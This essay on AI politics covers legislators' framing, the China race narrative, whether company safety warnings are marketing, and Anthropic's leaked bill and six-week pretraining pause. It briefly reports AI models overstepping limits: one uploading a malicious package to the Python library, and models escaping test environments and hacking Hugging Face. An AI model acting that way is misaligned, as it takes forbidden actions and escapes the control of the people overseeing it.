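Legislators do not simply adopt other people's frames. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and on a study of how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed AI regulations. Support for regulation often crossed party lines in those years, partly because neither party had an established position on AI.

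Supporters of a bill had a good deal of freedom in how they framed it. For example, they could present a rule about algorithms as a question of insurance pricing and avoid a fight over racial politics. Academics were especially useful advocates because both parties considered them credible. Cooperation between the parties became harder as lobbying became better organised, legislators proposed stronger rules and AI became linked to subjects on which the parties already disagreed.

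Only about 2% of the legislators the researchers contacted took part in the survey, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they may exaggerate how well cooperation worked. Still, the results suggest that a new frame has its best chance before the parties take sides. After that, legislators can judge a message partly by who is sending it.

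In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, a much larger study, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) also found clear differences between parties. They used a language model to find and classify discussion of AI and work in 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026, and counted four kinds of proposed response.

| Response to AI's effects on work | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Help organisations to adopt AI, or invest in it | 55.2% |
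| Regulate or restrict it | 21.8% |
| Train workers | 20.6% |
| Compensate people who lose out | 2.3% |

Warnings about job loss have not led to much discussion of income support, so a frame can draw attention to a problem without drawing attention to its usual remedy. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% of all speeches were about AI and work.

Conservative, liberal and radical-right parties mostly described AI as an opportunity, even though workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. Radical-left parties supported restrictions most consistently. Parties in government were more positive about AI than opposition parties, even after the researchers adjusted for party family, country and year. Ministers may therefore promote AI simply because they are in government. The study does not measure lobbying or commentary, so it cannot show how much either contributes to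 these differences.

### How the China frame developed

The idea of an AI race with China was common in Congress years before Build American AI paid influencers to repeat it. In Schiff's data, almost none of the AI posts by members of Congress mentioned international competition at the start of 2017, but about a quarter did by the end of 2019. Neither the public nor the New York Times seems to have led this change, and Schiff suggests that legislators may have listened to military and foreign-policy experts instead.

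| When | Who used the frame | How they used it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | Members of Congress | In a growing share of their posts about AI |
| Late 2021 | Schiff and Schiff | As a story to interest state legislators in a webinar |
| 2023 | Senator Chris Coons | To argue for AI that strengthens open markets and democracy |
| May 2025 | Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell | To say that the United States must win |
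| July 2025 | The White House | In the title of its plan, "Winning the AI Race" |
| Spring 2026 | Build American AI | In sample lines for "Team USA" videos |

Commercial interests were present well before the videos. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, one of the official bodies that promoted the frame. In 2020 the commission recommended that the government fund a national AI research infrastructure, which could also benefit technology companies. The frame predates the influencer campaign and so did not originate with it, but the industry may still have influenced it in other ways.

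*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, as concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that many promoters of the race stand to gain from investment or looser rules, and that the real race is between American companies.

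These critics dispute the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence and dominate the world with it. China could compete hard in chips and AI products without doing that. Still, some officials seem to have sincerely believed in a race. *The three main doctrines* also quotes an account of private conversations with President Biden's senior officials, every one of which "came back to China".

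People who use the China frame often want opposite policies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" at the May 2025 hearing. Banks did not cite a need for lighter rules when he proposed putting American chip buyers first, and his bill would restrict an American company's sales. The paid posts defending Nvidia's exports made the opposite case, that selling chips to China serves American interests. If money affects this debate, it may influence which China policies legislators favor more than whether they see China as a rival.

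Republicans and Democrats in Congress were already using this frame, so the influencer campaign of 2026 can at most have amplified it by spreading it to people who do not watch Senate hearings. Nobody appears to have checked whether any of those viewers then contacted a legislator. Build American AI still had good reason to choose this message, because a voter who repeated it to members of Congress would not have to change the members' minds.

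## Are companies' warnings about AI a form of marketing?

Build American AI had an obvious reason to tell voters about the threat from China. It is harder to see why an AI company would tell legislators that its own product might kill people. Many critics think companies do this because the warnings help sell the product.

### The case against the warnings

The word "criti-hype" comes from *You're Doing It Wrong* (Vinsel, 2021). Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, was complaining about critics rather than companies. He thought they took companies' boasts at face value and turned the promises into threats. Somebody who warns that an app can control people's minds, for example, has already accepted that the app works. The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives a later example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who says Mark Zuckerberg keeps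 selling investors an overblown story about Meta's power to make people buy things.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar criticism of the AI industry in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that people who promise AI will save the world and people who warn it will end the world are alike in exaggerating what the technology can do.

By 2026, critics on both the left and the right accused AI companies of using warnings as marketing. The New Republic mocked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for warning that his products might threaten humanity while the company prepared to sell shares. *The real AI doomsday scenario?*, an opinion article in the right-leaning Washington Examiner, called such warnings "doom trolling".

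A strong version of the argument has five premises:

1. A warning that a product is dangerous tells customers that it is powerful.
2. Investors pay more for a company whose product might transform the world, even for the worse.
3. Fear leads to rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot.
4. Talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now.
5. Companies issue the warnings because of these benefits.

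The first four could all be true of a company whose leaders are simply frightened. For the warnings to be marketing, the fifth must also be true, and critics have the least evidence for it.

### Do warnings sell products and shares?

Some warnings double as advertising. When Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for public release, it also advertised the model's ability to companies that pay for security. But a warning that a model is hard to control is a poor advertisement. For example, Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, mentions that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software, which would be unlikely to persuade a bank to choose Anthropic.

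Calling a product dangerous also gives governments a reason to restrict it. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. It isn't clear whether the companies' own warnings contributed, but they are unlikely to have made such an order harder to justify.

The claim that warnings about AI attract investors has been popular since at least 2023, when a *Nature* editorial made it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) accept that investment and warnings grew together. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, as talk of extinction spread. But they find no evidence that the talk attracted the money, and they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both.

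Anthropic's first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, gives more direct evidence about investors. The company's prospectus began its list of risks with "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). Investors still valued the company at $1.75 trillion by the end of the day (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). The warning did not scare them off, but this does not show that it attracted them, and companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

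### Do warnings produce rules that favour large companies?

Economists use "regulatory capture" for rules that end up serving the industry they are supposed to restrain. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* offers the analogy of a drug company that designs an approval process so costly that no cheap generic drugs reach the market. In June 2026 Amodei called for the government to have the power to block advanced models that fail independent safety tests. Anthropic could pay for those tests, but a group that gives its model away might not be able to.

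However, the industry as a whole does not act as if fear helps it. Leading the Future, a network that opposes AI regulation and that OpenAI's president helps to fund, has raised about three times what Anthropic gave to the main group supporting regulation. Critics who say that AI companies in general use fear to win regulation have to explain why so much of the industry's money goes to fighting it. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products.

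Anthropic could still be an exception, since it funds campaigns for regulation and might gain from rules that hurt its rivals. The rules it has proposed are the best evidence of what it wants.

#### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it represented proposals the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

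Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order to block a model, and that no other agency could suspend one.

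Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, identifies these weaknesses:

- Outside evaluators would certify themselves, with no licence and no required standards. The laboratories could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.
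- The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Since the draft would also override state laws on advanced AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

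Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legislative language for a few offices and left out some of what the company wanted. He said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that a company that circulates a bill tells Congress what it would settle for.

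Amodei conceded more in a December post, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) ("Training Claude while putting the brakes on AI?"). He wrote that Anthropic should not have presented the text as if it were a complete bill, and that the section on state laws was too broad. He denied that the company had given up on strict regulation and said it was seeking the toughest rules that could realistically pass.

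The draft was weaker than Anthropic's warnings would lead one to expect. This fits the suspicion that the company wants light rules for itself better than it fits the usual story of regulatory capture. A company that wanted to keep out small competitors would ask for expensive audits, and the draft would have allowed cheap ones. Political realism only partly justifies the draft, because a stricter bill already had sponsors from both parties. A better defence is that the company feared arbitrary treatment, since the government had removed its models from sale four months earlier.

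It also counts against the claim that the AI-safety movement works for Anthropic, because people in the movement led the attack on the bill.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use it to look responsible while they avoid dealing with the harm they already cause. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument and divide it into four supposed effects of such talk: hype and investment increase, technology executives dominate policy debates, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians write laws for the future.

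For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. The evidence on politicians is the most useful. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Companies also had to deal with present harms. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

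Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, though they accept that it could distract somewhat. Their examples show that politicians kept dealing with present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the researchers also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Hoes and Gilardi, a separate team, ran experiments with news headlines and also found no consistent distraction among readers.

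Critics of technology may cause some of the distraction themselves. *Start Where the Pain Is*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises a 2024 essay by Vinsel, who complains that academics who denounce technology's harms often study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet, instead of whatever is hurting people now.

### Warnings from outside the companies

The idea that AI might escape human control is older than the companies that now warn about it. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that rapidly improve themselves. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI's founding and seven years before Anthropic's. The companies may have made these ideas more popular, but their need to sell chatbots cannot explain where the ideas came from.

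Some people have also given up company jobs to issue warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Jacob Coxon wrote on leaving Anthropic that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in November 2026 that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Former employees may still own shares, but a pause would probably lower the value of those shares.

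The evidence from current employees is mixed. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. A slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, but signing required little of them, and they asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown.

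People outside AI companies can also gain from warning about AI. Some depend on grants from foundations that fear AI, and a professor can become famous by predicting disaster. But the marketing argument doesn't cover these interests, so critics would need a separate explanation for each group.

### The November pause

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely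 more than a few months apart.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects. As an experiment, the company promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

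The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer pause, estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's research would continue during the delay, and the model could use whatever the researchers discovered before its training began.

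In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to study the waiting periods, so their estimates are not an independent check.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause on pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
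| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Amodei wrote in September that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two". By these estimates, even a 60-day rule would gain about four months. The estimates all depend on a model in which AI soon takes over AI research, so anyone who doubts that has little reason to trust the exact figures.

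On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei compared the company to a driver who could go at 200 miles an hour but chooses to go at 90. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström instead compares it to a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that the company is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when it ought to stop.

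The 2-to-3-day estimate, though, measures the pause's benefit to the world, not its cost to Anthropic. A company could lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late even if the delay made almost nobody safer. So the small benefit is a good reason to call the pause inadequate, but it doesn't show that the pause was a publicity stunt.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before (AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026)). The warning may not have caused the rise, because the shares had also gained more than 10% in the previous session, before Amodei published his essay. To estimate the warning's effect, researchers would have to compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies on the same day.

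### How earlier claims turned out

People have dismissed company claims about AI as hype for years, and by December 2026 it was possible to check some of them.

| Claim | What happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019: the full version of its language model GPT-2 was too risky to release at once, because people might use it for fake news and spam | OpenAI released it nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse | Not borne out for that model |
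| Amodei, March 2025: AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year | In June 2026 he said AI wrote most of the code at major AI companies | Missed its deadlines, but right about the direction |
| Several companies: AI systems might get out of their developers' control | Models broke out of test environments and hacked the site Hugging Face | Borne out on a small scale |
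| Anthropic, April 2026: Mythos was a large advance in hacking | Government tests found a clear improvement, and outside firms confirmed thousands of flaws | Largely borne out |

Amodei made the forecast about code in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed as *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). His later statement, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is weaker because "most" could mean 55% and because it is about AI companies, where AI is most likely to write code. Still, many programmers had considered the original forecast absurd, and a sceptic who expected AI's share to stay small was further from the truth than Amodei was.

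The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in 2024 that it was "very unlikely and speculative" that AI systems could get out of control and destroy humanity. Models have since escaped from their test environments, which makes loss of control much less speculative. They have not caused destruction on the scale she was talking about, and the Hugging Face case does not settle whether they could.

GPT-2 is the best example for people who think warnings are marketing, because the warning made a modest model famous. OpenAI reasonably replied that it wanted to practise caution before models became really dangerous, but a company can say that about any false alarm. We also can't judge how often companies are right from four hand-picked claims, because each company has made many others.

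### Sincerity, profit and truth

Whether a company's warnings are true does not depend on whether the company profits from them or whether its leaders believe them. Amodei could believe his warnings, make money from them and still be wrong about AI, or he could issue them cynically and be right.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can make harm from AI worse, and says it is good that Amodei admits it (Karpf, 2026). But he does not trust the industry to restrain itself, and he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of Anthropic's shares. Lawfare similarly advises policymakers to consider Amodei's views while remembering how much money he has at stake.

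Doubting the danger itself requires arguments about AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, for example, argues that AI is a tool that people can keep under control without drastic new policies.

For judging sincerity, actions are better evidence than essays, but only if a cynical company would be unlikely to take them. Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that a company's leaders believe their warnings. If sincere leaders would announce a six-week delay 60% of the time and cynical ones 30% of the time, the announcement should raise the observer's estimate to 67%. A year-long delay while competitors carried on would be rare in either case. But if sincere leaders would do it 20% of the time and cynical ones 1%, it should raise the estimate to about 95%. (These percentages are made up.)

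By that standard, public agreement is weak evidence of sincerity. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all agreed within a day, according to Parekh, but none of them had to slow down unless the others did. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already objected, and he had a commercial reason to, since a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

Support for a law that would cost the company money is better evidence that its warnings are sincere, especially if the law has a real chance of passing. Anthropic could back the FRONTIER Act's licensing of evaluators, or ask for a rule that the government choose them instead of the company. It could also let evaluators publish their findings without its permission.

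Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company could announce in advance which test results would make it stop, and let outsiders run the tests. A company that cared only about its image would be reluctant to do that, because it might have to keep the promise just as a competitor was about to overtake it.
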